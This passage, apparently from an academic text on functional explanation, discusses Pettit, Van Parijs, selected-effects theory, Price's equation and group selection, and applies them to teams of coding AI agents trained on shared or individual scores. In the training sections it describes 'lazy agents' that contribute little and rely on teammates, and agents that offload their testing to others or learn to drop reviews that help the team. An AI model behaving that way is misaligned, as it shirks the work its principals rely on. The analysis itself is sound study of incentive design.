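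The evidence she should expect to find also depends on the mechanism. If villages copy whatever has worked for their neighbours, festivals that unite people more should become more common. But in Stinchcombe's loop, a more effective festival may end up smaller, because the group needs less of it. Without some idea of the mechanism, she could take evidence for a loop as evidence against it.

None of this requires mechanisms at the level of individuals, which Elster also demanded. Steel denied that the mechanisms have to describe how individuals interact. In the bakery example, an investigator could use the firms' accounts to trace how a pricing rule led to higher profits, and how those profits led to new branches, without learning what any owner thought.

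### A benefit that has never had to act

Everyone so far has assumed that the benefit helped produce or sustain the pattern. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, dropped that assumption. He granted that most functional explanations in social science come with no evidence that selection has occurred, but argued that a benefit can still explain a pattern's resilience, its tendency to return if disturbed.

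He asks us to imagine a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. Nothing pushes the ball off course, so it never touches the posts, and they do not explain why it started rolling straight or why it still does. But the posts would send the ball back if something knocked it sideways, so they explain why it would keep to the line under many disturbances that have not happened.

His social example is the golf club. Suppose golf clubs spread only because people enjoy golf. Clubs are also expensive, exclusive and close to the city, which makes them good places for well-off people to make business contacts. If fees rose sharply, members would ask whether to stay and would notice how useful the contacts were. Anyone who left would soon miss them. The clubs might therefore survive a rise in fees that would otherwise have emptied them, even if the contacts had played no part in their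 history.

The contacts in this story resemble the ancient rulers who never had to persuade anyone. Elster used them to show that a benefit may guarantee a pattern without having produced it. Pettit accepts that, but replies that the guarantee is worth explaining too. Biologists already give explanations of this sort. R. A. Fisher, for example, explained why many species have equal numbers of males and females. If either sex became scarce, parents who produced more of it would have an advantage, which would tend to restore the balance. This explains why the ratio is stable, whatever first made it equal.

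Not every benefit protects the practice that produces it. Pettit considers Davis and Moore's theory that unequal rewards help fill important positions. If rewards became equal and those positions stood empty, everybody might regret the change, but no individual could restore the old pay scale alone. The benefit would make inequality resilient only if some central body, such as a government, could be expected to restore unequal rewards. Pettit does not decide whether a government would, but if it would not, the explanation fails even as an account of resilience.

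The actions of several people with different motives can also combine to restore a pattern. In another of Pettit's examples, a government reduces the penalties for some kind of crime, and the overall crime rate falls. Eventually, someone still commits an outrageous crime of that kind. The media publicise it, the public is furious, and politicians who want to be re-elected promise harsher penalties, because no other response is short enough for a television sound bite. Harsh penalties return because they placate the public, although nobody planned the whole process.

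On Pettit's account, a functional explanation does not need a history, but it does need a mechanism that would restore the pattern if it were disturbed. In the golf and penalty examples, he can say who would act and what would prompt them. His doubt about inequality arises because he cannot be sure that anyone would act. An investigator who knew of no such mechanism could still learn that a pattern is resilient by watching it recover from disturbances, but she would need further evidence to attribute the recovery to the pattern's benefit. Pettit allows that a pattern may be resilient for other reasons, such as people's belief that it is morally right.

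### Origin, persistence and resilience

Some of the disagreement comes from treating different questions as one. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, argues that explaining something means showing why it happened instead of something else, and that an explanation should specify the mechanism that made the difference. He holds that Pettit and Frank Jackson's model of explanation answers a slightly different question from an account of the underlying process, so the two need not compete. Functional explanations can likewise address three different contrasts.

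One can ask about the pattern's *origin*, or why it appeared at all. The benefit can explain this if somebody foresaw it, as with the sundial, or if some process responded to the fact that the pattern would be beneficial. Otherwise, the pattern's origin has nothing to do with its benefit.

Explaining *persistence* means explaining why the pattern has lasted. The benefit does this only if past benefits helped to keep the pattern going, so a feedback loop must actually have operated. The pattern may have begun for a quite different reason. Marx, whom Cohen quotes, said that the plague of 1349 was the immediate pretext for England's first Statute of Labourers, but that legislation of this kind lasted for centuries after the pretext had disappeared. Similarly, one of Cohen's ten communities took up religion because of the prophet's looks, but it is still there because of religion's benefit. Explaining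 why the only surviving community is religious requires both facts.

*Resilience* concerns what would happen if something disturbed the pattern. It requires a mechanism that is ready to act now, but no particular history. According to Pettit, evidence of resilience can still be a clue to persistence, because a mechanism that would protect a pattern today may already have protected it from earlier threats. That inference holds only if there were such threats and the mechanism was in place when they came.

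Old messages may show how the coding agents' review routine began, but its persistence depends on whether the faults that reviewers caught affected what the agents did later. To test the routine's resilience, the company could remove every mention of review from the agents' shared notes and see whether the routine came back. Even if it did, the agents might be copying old requests for review from their message history, so the company would also need to know whether the routine returned in teams where reviewers had no faults to catch.

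## Which feedback loops give a pattern a function

Some feedback loops from an effect to its cause do not give the cause a function. If a man's obesity stops him exercising, and the lack of exercise keeps him obese, it would be odd to say that the function of his obesity is to stop him exercising. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs used this example while working out which loops could support functional explanations of social practices.

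### Selection among many, reinforcement within one

Van Parijs's *Evolutionary explanation in the social sciences* (1981) concentrated on two kinds of process. In selection, a feature becomes common because the entities that have it survive or multiply, as the bakeries with a profitable pricing rule did. In reinforcement, a feature replaces its alternatives within a single entity, as when the fisherman kept tying the knot that saved his nets.

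Elster had written that functional analysis has no place in social science because nothing there corresponds to natural selection. Van Parijs (1986), in *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado*, replied that reinforcement could provide the mechanism instead, and that it differs from selection in three ways. It depends on how satisfied the fisherman is rather than on how many bakeries survive. It also requires somebody to notice, however vaguely, that the knot saved the nets, while the bakers need not notice what their rule does for them. Finally, reinforcement can explain a change in one particular fisherman. Selection explains why most bakeries in the town use the rule, but any one of them may use it only because the owner's parents did.

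Reinforcement need not find the best practice. In one version that Van Parijs describes, a group keeps its habits as long as its satisfaction stays above some threshold. Below the threshold, it changes them more or less blindly until it finds something good enough. He distinguishes this process from mere stability, which it resembles. Waves will toss an uneven stone about a beach until it lands on its one flat side, where it tends to stay. That position is stable, but nothing has reinforced it, and resting on that side has no function.

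The anthropologist Michel Verdon (1985) thought that reinforcement explained very little. In *Midwife or Toad?*, he pointed out that Van Parijs had defined function statements as claims that a feature persists because its consequences are good, and had then explained this persistence by saying that people keep what satisfies them. Applied to Durkheim's theory of ritual, this means that people hold rituals because rituals maximise their chances of satisfaction. Verdon complained that this raised no new questions and made the theory no easier to test. He is right when the only evidence that a practice satisfies people is that they continue it. His objection doesn't apply to the fisherman, because we can count the nets he loses.

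### Selected effects

Philosophers of biology have faced the same problem with animal organs. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed an answer that Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later developed into the selected-effects theory. On this theory, a trait's proper function is roughly whatever natural selection, or a similar process, has recently favoured it for. For example, biologists led by Tim Caro have argued that zebras' stripes deter biting flies. If so, striped zebras left more offspring because flies avoided them, which is partly why zebras have stripes today.

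Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, lists three requirements for a theory of function. It should distinguish functions from lucky accidents. Noses help people breathe and also hold up glasses, but only the breathing helped noses to spread. The theory should also explain why a trait is there, which the selected-effects theory does by citing what earlier traits of the same type did. Finally, it should allow for malfunction. A broken arm still has functions it cannot perform, because its functions depend on its history rather than its present condition.

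If the coding agents' review routine lasted because reviews caught faults, then catching faults is its function and explains why the routine is still there. The friendly greeting at the top of each review, which the agents copied along with the routine, is an accident. If a reviewer starts approving every change without reading it, the review is malfunctioning.

### Keeping without copying

According to the traditional theory, only things that reproduce or get copied have functions. Garson thinks this restriction is arbitrary and argues against it, starting from cases the theory's defenders already accept.

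When an antibody meets the foreign body it fits, the immune system makes many more of that antibody. When an animal tries various actions and gets food by pulling a lever, it pulls the lever more often. Millikan treats each pull as a copy of an earlier one, but one could equally say that the animal has kept one disposition over others, without copying anything.

Garson's next case clearly involves no copying. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre. These connections, called synapses, compete for a single place, and two weeks later only one nerve cell is still connected. Experiments on kittens in the 1960s found similar competition in the brain. If the experimenters covered one eye from birth, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. This did not happen if they covered both eyes, so disuse alone could not explain the change, and the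 active connections must have driven out the inactive ones.

Garson concludes that the surviving synapse has a function, which is to do whatever caused it to survive. This conclusion meets the same three demands as before, because it separates what the synapse was kept for from its other effects, explains why the synapse is there, and allows that the synapse may later fail to perform that function. Anyone who accepts the selected-effects theory for those reasons should therefore accept that being kept longer than the alternatives is enough to give something a function. Garson defines a trait's function as an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population.

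Retention alone can make a good rule more common, even if nobody copies it. Suppose that 100 bakeries use a good pricing rule and 100 use a bad one, that no new bakeries open, and that nobody changes rules. Each year 10% of the first group and 20% of the second close. After twelve years about 28 of the first group and 7 of the second remain, so the good rule's share has risen from 50% to 80%. But only 35 bakeries are left, and the number will keep falling unless new ones open.

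Garson thinks that a process can strengthen a connection without giving it a function. According to Hebb's rule, if one nerve cell often activates another, the link between them grows stronger. When no rival link loses out, he sees no selection and so no new function. Coding agents that merely copy last week's requests for review could likewise be said to give those requests no new function.

### The trouble with rocks

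If outlasting the alternatives is enough to give something a function, we may have to assign functions to things that have none. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones because they resist erosion, but nobody thinks a hard rock is malfunctioning if it erodes anyway.

Garson replied that selection happens only within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Scattered rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes does not affect the others. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks, in which the waves make the harder rocks grind down the softer ones. Garson answered that in a real population each member affects many others. He imagined ten rocks stacked in rows of four, three, two and one, each affecting only the rocks that it touches. Of the 45 possible pairs, 18 touch, which gives a score of 18/45, or 0.4, too low for the pile to be much of a population.

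Critics easily found examples that raise the score, such as rocks that collide with one another as they tumble down a mountain or turn for months in a polishing machine. In a later paper, Garson admits that his earlier reply fails and adopts a modified version of a suggestion by Peter Schulte, who had required that the members of a population compete. Garson now says that members must affect one another through their use of some common resource, whether they compete for it or help one another to get it. Two mice running for the same food pellet meet this condition, but colliding rocks do not.

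Garson also points out that requiring copying would not have solved the problem. Clay crystals can probably multiply at different rates depending on their features, and they do not have functions either.

The new condition excludes some cases that look like selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin imagined two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other, and he counted this as natural selection. Similarly, if each bakery were in a different town and they shared no customers, bakeries with the good rule would still outlast the others, and their profits would still explain why the rule had become common. So a sociologist who wants to know only whether a benefit keeps a practice going does not need to settle the argument about rocks. That argument matters more to someone who wants to say that the practice has malfunctioned.

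The condition that practices compete for a common resource is fairly easy to meet within one team of coding agents. Reviews, automatic tests and rereading one's own work all take up the agents' limited time, so more of one leaves less for the others. If the team keeps reviews and drops the rest because reviews catch more faults, the practices have competed for that time.

### Loops without rivals

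Other theorists, including Gerhard Schlosser and Peter McLaughlin, hold that a trait can get a function from the right sort of feedback loop even if there was never an alternative to it. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno 2009) develops a version of this idea for systems that maintain themselves through the joint work of different parts. A heart moves blood, the blood supplies the rest of the body, and the body keeps the heart alive. In this account, the heart's function is its contribution to an organisation that in turn maintains the heart. The body's present organisation explains why the heart is still there and sets the standard it has to meet, whether or not hearts ever outcompeted an alternative.

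This account can deal with the case of the obese man, since his obesity sustains itself but does not help to maintain him. But one has to say which system is being maintained. A committee might do nothing except secure its own budget for the following year. Securing the budget maintains the committee, but the organisation that pays for it would be better off without the committee.

In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) allow that an ecosystem might have the kind of organisation required for functions, in which the parts depend on one another for their existence, but they think it highly unlikely that anything outside biology does. A team of coding agents would probably not qualify. Reviews may please customers, whose payments keep the agents running, but the agents do not produce the machines or electricity they depend on.

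García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, object to the selected-effects theory on different grounds. They argue that selection is only a filter, which lets traits through or blocks them. A trait must already be useful before the filter can favour it, so they think function should depend on this earlier benefit. William Harvey discovered what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, without knowing about natural selection. A useful mutation helps the first animal that has it, before any selection for it has occurred. Many traits that selection eliminated were also useful, but less so than the ones that replaced them.

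They are right that the benefit comes first. The first time a second agent catches a fault, the review is useful even though nobody has yet repeated it for that reason. But this usefulness is a role function, the kind Harvey identified when he discovered how the heart works. Garson accepts that use of the word in *How to be a function pluralist* and cites a study of the eyespots on butterflies' wings, which showed that they draw attacks away from vital organs and made no claim about their history. The eliminated traits support the selected-effects theory as an explanation of why something is there. They were useful and still disappeared, so usefulness alone cannot explain why other traits stayed.

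### When the loop stops

A trait can persist after the process that gave it a function has stopped. The ancestors of ostriches used their wings to fly, and certain cavefish still have eyes even though selection no longer maintains them. If any past selection were enough to give a trait a function now, ostrich wings would still have the function of flight, and the wings of every ostrich would be malfunctioning.

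Defenders of the selected-effects theory avoid this by counting only recent history. For Peter Godfrey-Smith, a function is an effect that explains why selection has recently maintained the trait. Paul Griffiths made "recently" more exact by using a period long enough for a useless trait to have begun to degenerate. If the effect did not help to keep the trait common during that period, the trait is vestigial with respect to that effect. It may have acquired another function, as ostrich wings have for balance and display.

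Griffiths's test gives different periods for different practices. Suppose the company installs automatic tests that catch every fault a reviewer would catch, and the agents keep reviewing. If they usually drop unhelpful routines within two weeks, then after a few months catching faults is no longer the function of the reviews. If they revise their routines once a year, it is too early to tell. Either way, the reviews no longer make a difference, but they are still done properly, so they are not malfunctioning like the agent that approves changes unread.

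A pattern can also gain a function after it first appears. Feathers seem to have evolved as insulation in dinosaurs and only later became useful for flight, after which selection reshaped them for it.

### What a loop has to supply

These theories disagree about rivals and copying, but an investigator who proposes a loop of selection or reinforcement can be asked to show that four requirements are met. The requirements are the same whether the loop acts on routines, agents or whole teams. A routine can meet all four without giving its team a goal.

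- There has to be variation. Some teams must work without reviews, or one team must sometimes skip them, or else nothing can favour reviewing over the alternatives.
- What happens next has to be sensitive to the benefit. Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, contrasts learning from rewards with a lion cub that learns to hunt by watching adults. The cub gets no feedback from hunts of its own, so its success cannot yet have shaped what it learned. Feedback can also mislead. Artiga describes a mouse that falls ill after eating blackberries contaminated by acid rain and avoids blackberries from then on, although they are the most nutritious fruit in its diet. A team that adopts reviews after one bad release could be making the same mistake.
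- Something has to carry the pattern forward, by being either kept or copied. For the agents it could be a file of notes, a record of past changes or the settings of the underlying model. If every run started afresh with none of these, the faults that reviewers caught this week could not affect next week's routine.
- There has to be enough time, which really means enough trials. Millions of speakers can each try out a way of talking, but a whole society rarely changes its economic system. Van Parijs saw a dilemma here. If such changes are rare, a society will probably never find the best system, and if they are frequent, it has not settled on one. His threshold version of reinforcement needs fewer trials, but it supports only the weaker claim that very bad systems do not last long.

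## Benefit to the group and selection of the group

A practice that benefits a group can last because of some other benefit. The biologist George C. Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) illustrates this with deer. Wolves catch slow deer more often than fast ones, so over many generations deer become fast. The herd is then harder to catch, but only because each deer in it is. Williams called this a "herd of fleet deer". He contrasted it with a "fleet herd of deer", which would have some organisation that evolved because it helped herds to escape. For example, the strongest adults might drop back to shield other deer's calves.

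Williams counted a feature as a group adaptation only if it evolved because it benefits the group; otherwise he called the benefit fortuitous (Okasha and Paternotte 2012, *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*). According to Wilson (2024, *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*), few biologists before Williams's book had appreciated that group adaptations need special conditions. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, Sober and Wilson call the book a landmark, though they disagree with Williams about group selection.

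The coding agents' review routine could be like the deer's speed. If the company removes whichever agents cause the most faults, agents that ask for reviews will outlast teammates that don't, and eventually every agent will ask for them. The routine would then have the proper function of protecting the agent that asks, and the team's reliability would be a by-product.

### Losing inside every group and gaining overall

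In the deer example, what helps the individual also helps the herd, but other behaviour helps the group at the individual's expense. The philosopher Okasha quotes Darwin's 1871 suggestion that a tribe with many members ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Yet within any tribe, such people do worse than their selfish neighbours. Selection depends on relative success, as Wilson stresses, so a trait can spread by giving its owner an advantage over the rest of the group, even if it makes the whole group worse off.

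A small example shows how the two effects combine. Two groups have 100 members each. In the first, 80 members share their food, and in the second, 20 do. Offspring behave as their parents did. Sharing helps everyone in the group, so each member leaves 1 + p offspring, where p is the group's proportion of sharers, but sharing reduces the sharer's own offspring by c. If c is 0.2, a sharer in the first group leaves 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 offspring and a non-sharer leaves 1.8.

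| | Sharers at the start | Sharers after one generation, c = 0.2 | Sharers after one generation, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 of 100 (80%) | 128 of 164 (78.0%) | 104 of 140 (74.3%) |
| Second group | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 116 (17.2%) | 14 of 110 (12.7%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 148 of 280 (52.9%) | 118 of 250 (47.2%) |

Sharers become a smaller part of each group at either cost. When the cost is 0.2, they still become a larger part of the whole population, because the group where most of them live grows so much faster.

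George Price found an equation in 1972 that separates the two effects. In the form that Okasha and Paternotte use, with the symbols adapted to this example, it is

w̄ Δq = Cov(Wₖ, pₖ) + Average[Covₖ(w, s)]

On the left, Δq is the change in the proportion of sharers in the whole population, and w̄ is the average number of offspring per member. "Cov" stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low.

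The first term on the right, the between-group term, compares the average number of offspring in each group, Wₖ, with that group's proportion of sharers, pₖ. It is positive if groups with more sharers grow faster. The second, the within-group term, compares each member's number of offspring, w, with whether that member shares (s is 1 for a sharer and 0 otherwise) inside each group, then averages the results over the groups. It is negative if sharers have fewer offspring than the other members of their own group.

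When c is 0.2, members of the first group leave 1.64 offspring on average and members of the second leave 1.16, so w̄ is 1.40. Each group differs from the overall average by 0.24 in offspring and by 0.3 in its proportion of sharers. The covariance between groups is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, and dividing by w̄ gives +0.051. The covariance inside each group is −0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.032, and dividing by w̄ gives −0.023. The two terms sum to about +0.029, so sharers rise from 50% to 52.9%.

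When c is 0.5, the between-group term is +0.036 and the within-group term is −0.064, so sharers fall to 47.2%. The group with more sharing still grows faster, by 40% compared with 10%. A researcher who noticed only that groups with more sharing did better might conclude that group benefit maintains the practice, even though the practice is declining.

In this example, sharing spreads only if c is below 0.36, which is also the fraction of the variance in sharing that lies between the groups. The variance between groups is 0.3² = 0.09, and the variance across all 200 individuals is 0.25. If the two groups had been more alike, c would have had to be lower for sharing to spread.

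Even at a cost of 0.2, the gain is temporary if the groups never split or mix. Repeating the calculation for each generation shows sharers reaching about 60% of the population after five generations, then declining to below half in the eleventh. By then nearly everyone belongs to the first group, where non-sharers are steadily replacing sharers. For sharing to last, something has to keep renewing the differences between groups. For example, sharers might leave to start new groups together.

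### A positive between-group term is not enough

Price's equation can show selection between groups even when an individual's group has no effect on its reproduction. Suppose that fast deer leave 1.5 offspring and slow deer leave 1, whatever herd they live in, and that one herd is 80% fast and the other 20%. The herds' averages are 1.40 and 1.10, the same as those of the sharing groups when c was 0.5, so the between-group term is again +0.036. But no deer gains anything from having fast companions. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) acknowledge this problem, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton had raised using the example of good eyesight.

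Okasha and Paternotte recommend a different method, contextual analysis, for anyone who wants to keep Williams's distinction. It uses a regression to estimate how an individual's number of offspring is affected by its own trait, holding the group's composition fixed, and by the group's composition, holding the individual's trait fixed. For the deer, the effect of the individual's trait is +0.5 and the effect of the group's composition is zero. For the sharers, when the cost is 0.5, these effects are −0.5 and +1 respectively.

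As Gardner and Grafen point out, contextual analysis has its own fault, because it can detect group selection even when every group does equally well. Biologists use both approaches, and Gardner (2017) defines between-group selection for each in *Group Selection*. Contextual analysis is more relevant to functional explanation. If a practice is supposed to exist because it benefits the group, belonging to a group that has the practice should make some difference to the members.

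### When a group as a whole is adapted

Gardner and Grafen set a much stricter condition for treating the group itself as adapted. They picture each group as an agent that chooses its own organisation to leave as many offspring as possible, and ask whether this correctly predicts how natural selection will act. For example, if every group already had the best possible organisation, no gene should become more common. If every group fell equally short of the best, some new variant should be able to spread. If groups differed in how well they did, the genes associated with the better groups should become more common.

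They consider six such links between selection and optimal design. All six hold if the members of each group are genetically identical. Four hold if the members differ genetically but have the same expected number of offspring. If members differ in both respects, none of the six can be relied on. For instance, in the sharing example with a cost of 0.5, someone who thought of the groups as agents would predict that sharing would spread, since it makes groups grow, but competition within the groups makes it less common.

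Two links fail in the second case because a better organisation might need several different variants in the same group, and nothing ensures that they will end up together. Okasha and Paternotte are not convinced that this distinguishes groups from individual organisms. A better organism may also need several mutations at once, and the corresponding theory for individuals assumes that they can occur.

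Gardner and Grafen recognise that competition within a real group never disappears entirely, but they accept talk of group adaptation where competition is negligible. Competition nearly disappears among honeybee workers because they police one another's attempts to reproduce. But on this account the policing cannot be a group adaptation, since the colony counts as an adapted unit only once competition has been suppressed. Gardner and Grafen explain the policing by each worker's genetic interest in her own relatives, which may differ from the colony's interests.

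Okasha's idea of unity of purpose helps to explain why the condition is so strict. Biologists often describe an organism as if it were a rational agent. In an example from *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022), they say that a female rat kills her malformed offspring because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. Okasha has argued that such descriptions are appropriate only if something's traits all serve the same overall goal. An animal's eyes, legs and liver all contribute to its survival and reproduction. Groups have this unity less often. Even in a colony with sterile workers, the interests of the queen and the workers may conflict over how many males and females the colony raises.

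A functional explanation of a single practice requires less. When sharing costs 0.2, it spreads because it benefits groups, even though sharers do worse than their neighbours. This benefit can partly explain why sharing is common, but it doesn't justify assuming that the groups' other habits benefit them too.

### How fast human groups replace one another

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated how quickly selection among human groups could spread a custom. They used ethnographers' reports from New Guinea, where neighbouring groups often fought. Many defeated groups broke up as their survivors went to live with friends and relatives elsewhere. In the five areas with good enough records, between 2% and 31% of groups disappeared in each generation. The researchers calculated that, at these rates, a single beneficial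 custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread from one group to most of the others.

That is too slow to explain customs that change within a lifetime, although it might help to explain how complex societies developed over millennia. The estimate is also optimistic, because groups can lose wars for reasons unrelated to the custom. The extinction rates also do not show that any particular custom spread in this way.

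Boyd and Richerson later argued that a group's customs can disappear while the group survives. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002) models people who copy their more successful neighbours, including neighbours in other groups. A beneficial custom can then spread much faster than it would if its spread depended on war between groups. But this only works if people copy the custom that made their neighbours successful, and they might instead copy something irrelevant, such as the neighbours' hats.

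Another reply concerns how much groups differ. *Culture Rather Than Genes Provides Greater Scope for the Evolution of Large-Scale Human Prosociality* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) reports that, on average, about 8% of the variation in answers to a values survey lay between neighbouring countries, compared with about 0.5% of genetic variation. With benefits like those in the sharing example, a practice could then spread at a cost of up to 0.08 if people inherited it culturally, but only up to 0.005 if they inherited it genetically. Culture therefore leaves more room for group selection than genes do, but this does not show that selection produced the differences, and a survey of modern nations may be a poor guide to small communities.

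### Teams of identical agents

A company that runs AI agents can choose to remove much of the competition inside a group, for example by running every agent in a team on the same model with the same instructions. Like the members of a genetically identical group, the agents then have no inherited differences, so the within-group term is zero and no inherited trait can spread at the expense of teammates.

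Suppose instead that one group in the sharing example consisted entirely of sharers and the other had none. If each sharer gave up 0.5 offspring by sharing, members of the first group would leave 1.5 offspring each and members of the second would leave 1. Sharers would rise from 50% of the population to 60%, whereas the same sacrifice reduced them to 47.2% in the mixed groups. All the variation now lies between the groups, so sharing spreads whenever it leaves the group better off, which it does if each sharer gives up less than 1 offspring.

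Another way is to deploy and replace whole teams. If the company keeps or discards all of a team's agents together, no agent can outlast its teammates, even if they run on different models. Training that rewards every agent for the team's result also weakens competition inside the team.

The two arrangements can look alike from outside. Okasha and Paternotte distinguish individuals who share a common fate from individuals who merely have identical fates. Agents that the company replaces as a team share a common fate. Copies that it judges one at a time may all survive because they are equally good, like equally fast deer. Contextual analysis cannot separate the two cases while the copies are identical, because it requires members of the same group to differ from each other. Okasha and Paternotte propose asking what would happen if some members were different. The company could put one careless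 agent into a team of careful ones. If it discards only the careless agent, the others' survival depended on their own work, but if it keeps or discards the whole team, the agents share a common fate.

A common fate also changes what a trait is for. If wolves always took whole herds or none, a deer's speed would help it only by making the herd faster, and deer would be fast because speed benefits the herd. When a company judges only whole teams of agents, even an agent's habit of checking its own work lasts because it helps the team.

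Copies of one model can still diverge as they work, because they accumulate different notes and messages. Suppose an agent starts asking its teammates to do its testing, which lets it finish more tasks. If the agents imitate whichever teammate has finished the most tasks, the habit will spread through the team while the team gets slower. The habits compete even though the agents' underlying models remain identical. So the company has to ask what the agents pass on, and whether it varies within the team.

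Removing competition inside a team does not by itself create selection between teams. If a company has only one team, or keeps all its teams whatever they produce, both terms of Price's equation are zero.

Even when teams compete, a successful team's routine has to reach its successors. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, study a similar problem in insect colonies where only the queen reproduces. There is no competition inside such a colony, and all six of Gardner and Grafen's links hold. But if the workers' genes shape the colony, selection can act on their contribution only if the queen is at least distantly related to them, because otherwise she cannot pass those genes on. If the workers could also reproduce, all six links would fail.

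By analogy, suppose a company builds each new team from the lead agent's instructions and deletes everything else. The other agents might work out a review routine that makes their team the best in the company, but the next team would start without it unless some of it had reached the lead agent's instructions.

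## Retraining on the collective's results

A routine can also reach later teams through the model they run on. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and a company can adjust these according to how well its teams do. The company gives a team a task, scores the result, and changes each agent's weights so that what the agent did becomes more likely after a good score and less likely after a bad one. Then it sets the team to work again. If reviews raise the score, and the higher score makes agents more likely to ask for reviews, the feedback loop is complete.

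### What the score rewards

The usual method of adjusting the weights is the policy gradient. An agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each thing it might do in a given situation. Let θᵢ be the weights of agent i, aᵢ what it did, h the situation and G the team's score. Training moves θᵢ in the direction

E[G × ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | h)]

The part beginning with ∇ is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of what the agent did. Multiplying by G makes that change larger after a high score, and E means the average over many attempts. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) point out in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that giving every agent the team's score moves each agent's weights, on average, in the direction that improves the team's results. The agents need not share weights. In *NeuroMAS* (2026), for example, all the agents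 receive the same final reward, but each updates only its own weights.

Suppose a coding agent asks for a review half the time, and its team's projects succeed with probability 0.9 if it asks and 0.7 if it does not. Treat its weights as a single number, its tendency to ask, which gives a probability p of asking. For the standard S-shaped curve relating the two, the gradient on this tendency is p(1 − p) times the difference that asking makes to the score:

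0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.05

The agent will therefore ask more often. If the company instead scores each agent only on its own speed, and asking for a review lowers that score by 0.05, the gradient becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.05) = −0.0125, so the agent learns to stop asking. Reviews help the team as much as before, but that benefit no longer keeps the agent asking for them.

Some developers combine the two kinds of score. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), an agent's reward is α times the team's reward plus a reward for its own role. With such a mixture, the gradient on asking for reviews would be 0.25 × (0.2α − 0.05), which is positive only if α is above 0.25. So an agent's reward can include the team's score but give it too little weight to sustain a routine that helps the team.

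Reinforcement needs variation because of the factor p(1 − p). When the agent asks 99% of the time, this factor is about 0.01, so training has little effect in either direction. If each step changes the tendency by exactly the gradient, raising the probability from 50% to 99% takes about 540 steps with a benefit of 0.2. If reviews then became useless and asking had a benefit of −0.05, returning to 50% would take more than 2,000 steps, and the routine would be vestigial for much of that time.

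### Credit assignment

The gradient of 0.05 is an average, and a single project gives very little information about it. The company would need about 316 projects to reduce the standard error of its estimate to half the gradient. Subtracting the usual success rate, 0.8, from each score leaves the average gradient unchanged but reduces the number of projects needed to about 60.

In a team, each agent's score also depends on its teammates' luck. Credit assignment means working out which agents, and which of their actions, were responsible for a shared result. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that rewarding only the agent whose work the team used trains agents to get their own work chosen, which may not help the team. In their example, two agents answer a question and a program picks the first agent's answer 80% of the time. If both answers are right, the team would do equally well without the first agent,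 yet that agent receives an average reward of 0.8.

Ben-Gal and Tong prefer to take the team's score and subtract an estimate that does not depend on the agent's own output, such as how well the team would have done without that agent. In their experiment with nine small language models answering school mathematics questions, this kind of signal worked faster than the shared score. With three models, they found no clear difference. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes another method, in which a language model reads the whole conversation and assesses what each agent contributed.

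A shared score can also give an agent no incentive to work. If a second reviewer already catches every fault, the first reviewer's effort does not change the result, so the gradient on that effort is zero, and any penalty on effort makes it negative. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on others, as a persistent problem in jointly trained teams.

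Training can reinforce useless habits too. Suppose an agent begins half its messages with a greeting that has no effect on the software. In a batch of ten projects, five with greetings and five without, eight succeed. If both failures are among the projects without greetings, the estimated gradient on greeting is +0.1, twice the true gradient on reviews. Chance produces this split in 22% of such batches, and the opposite split equally often. These errors tend to cancel over many batches, but a run of errors in the greeting's favour can make it almost universal, leaving too little variation for training to remove it quickly.

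A useless habit can also spread without luck, as it did when the coding agents copied a greeting along with the review routine. Training has the same result if the same weights make an agent ask for reviews and greet its colleagues, because strengthening one habit then strengthens the other.

More precise scoring reduces the problem. The method in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards each part of a message separately, since one message may contain useful information, repetition and questions. Without such scoring, a habit's spread during training on team scores is only weak evidence that the habit helped.

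### Copying transcripts with and without a filter

A company can also fine-tune its agents to imitate transcripts of earlier work. Whether this gives a routine a function depends on how the company chooses the transcripts.

Suppose the company has transcripts of 100 projects, half of them with reviews. Of the 50 reviewed projects, 45 succeed, compared with 35 of the other 50. If the company keeps only the successes, 45 of the remaining 80 transcripts, or 56%, contain reviews. A model that imitates them accurately will ask for reviews 56% of the time. Each further round multiplies the ratio of reviewed to unreviewed projects by 0.9/0.7, so the share with reviews reaches 78% after five rounds and 93% after ten. This is selection, because reviews help projects succeed and the company therefore copies reviewed projects at a higher rate.

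If the company instead trains on all 100 transcripts, the new model asks for reviews half the time, as the old one did, and would do so even if reviews were useless or harmful. It is like an agent that copies last week's requests for review, except that the copying happens through the weights.

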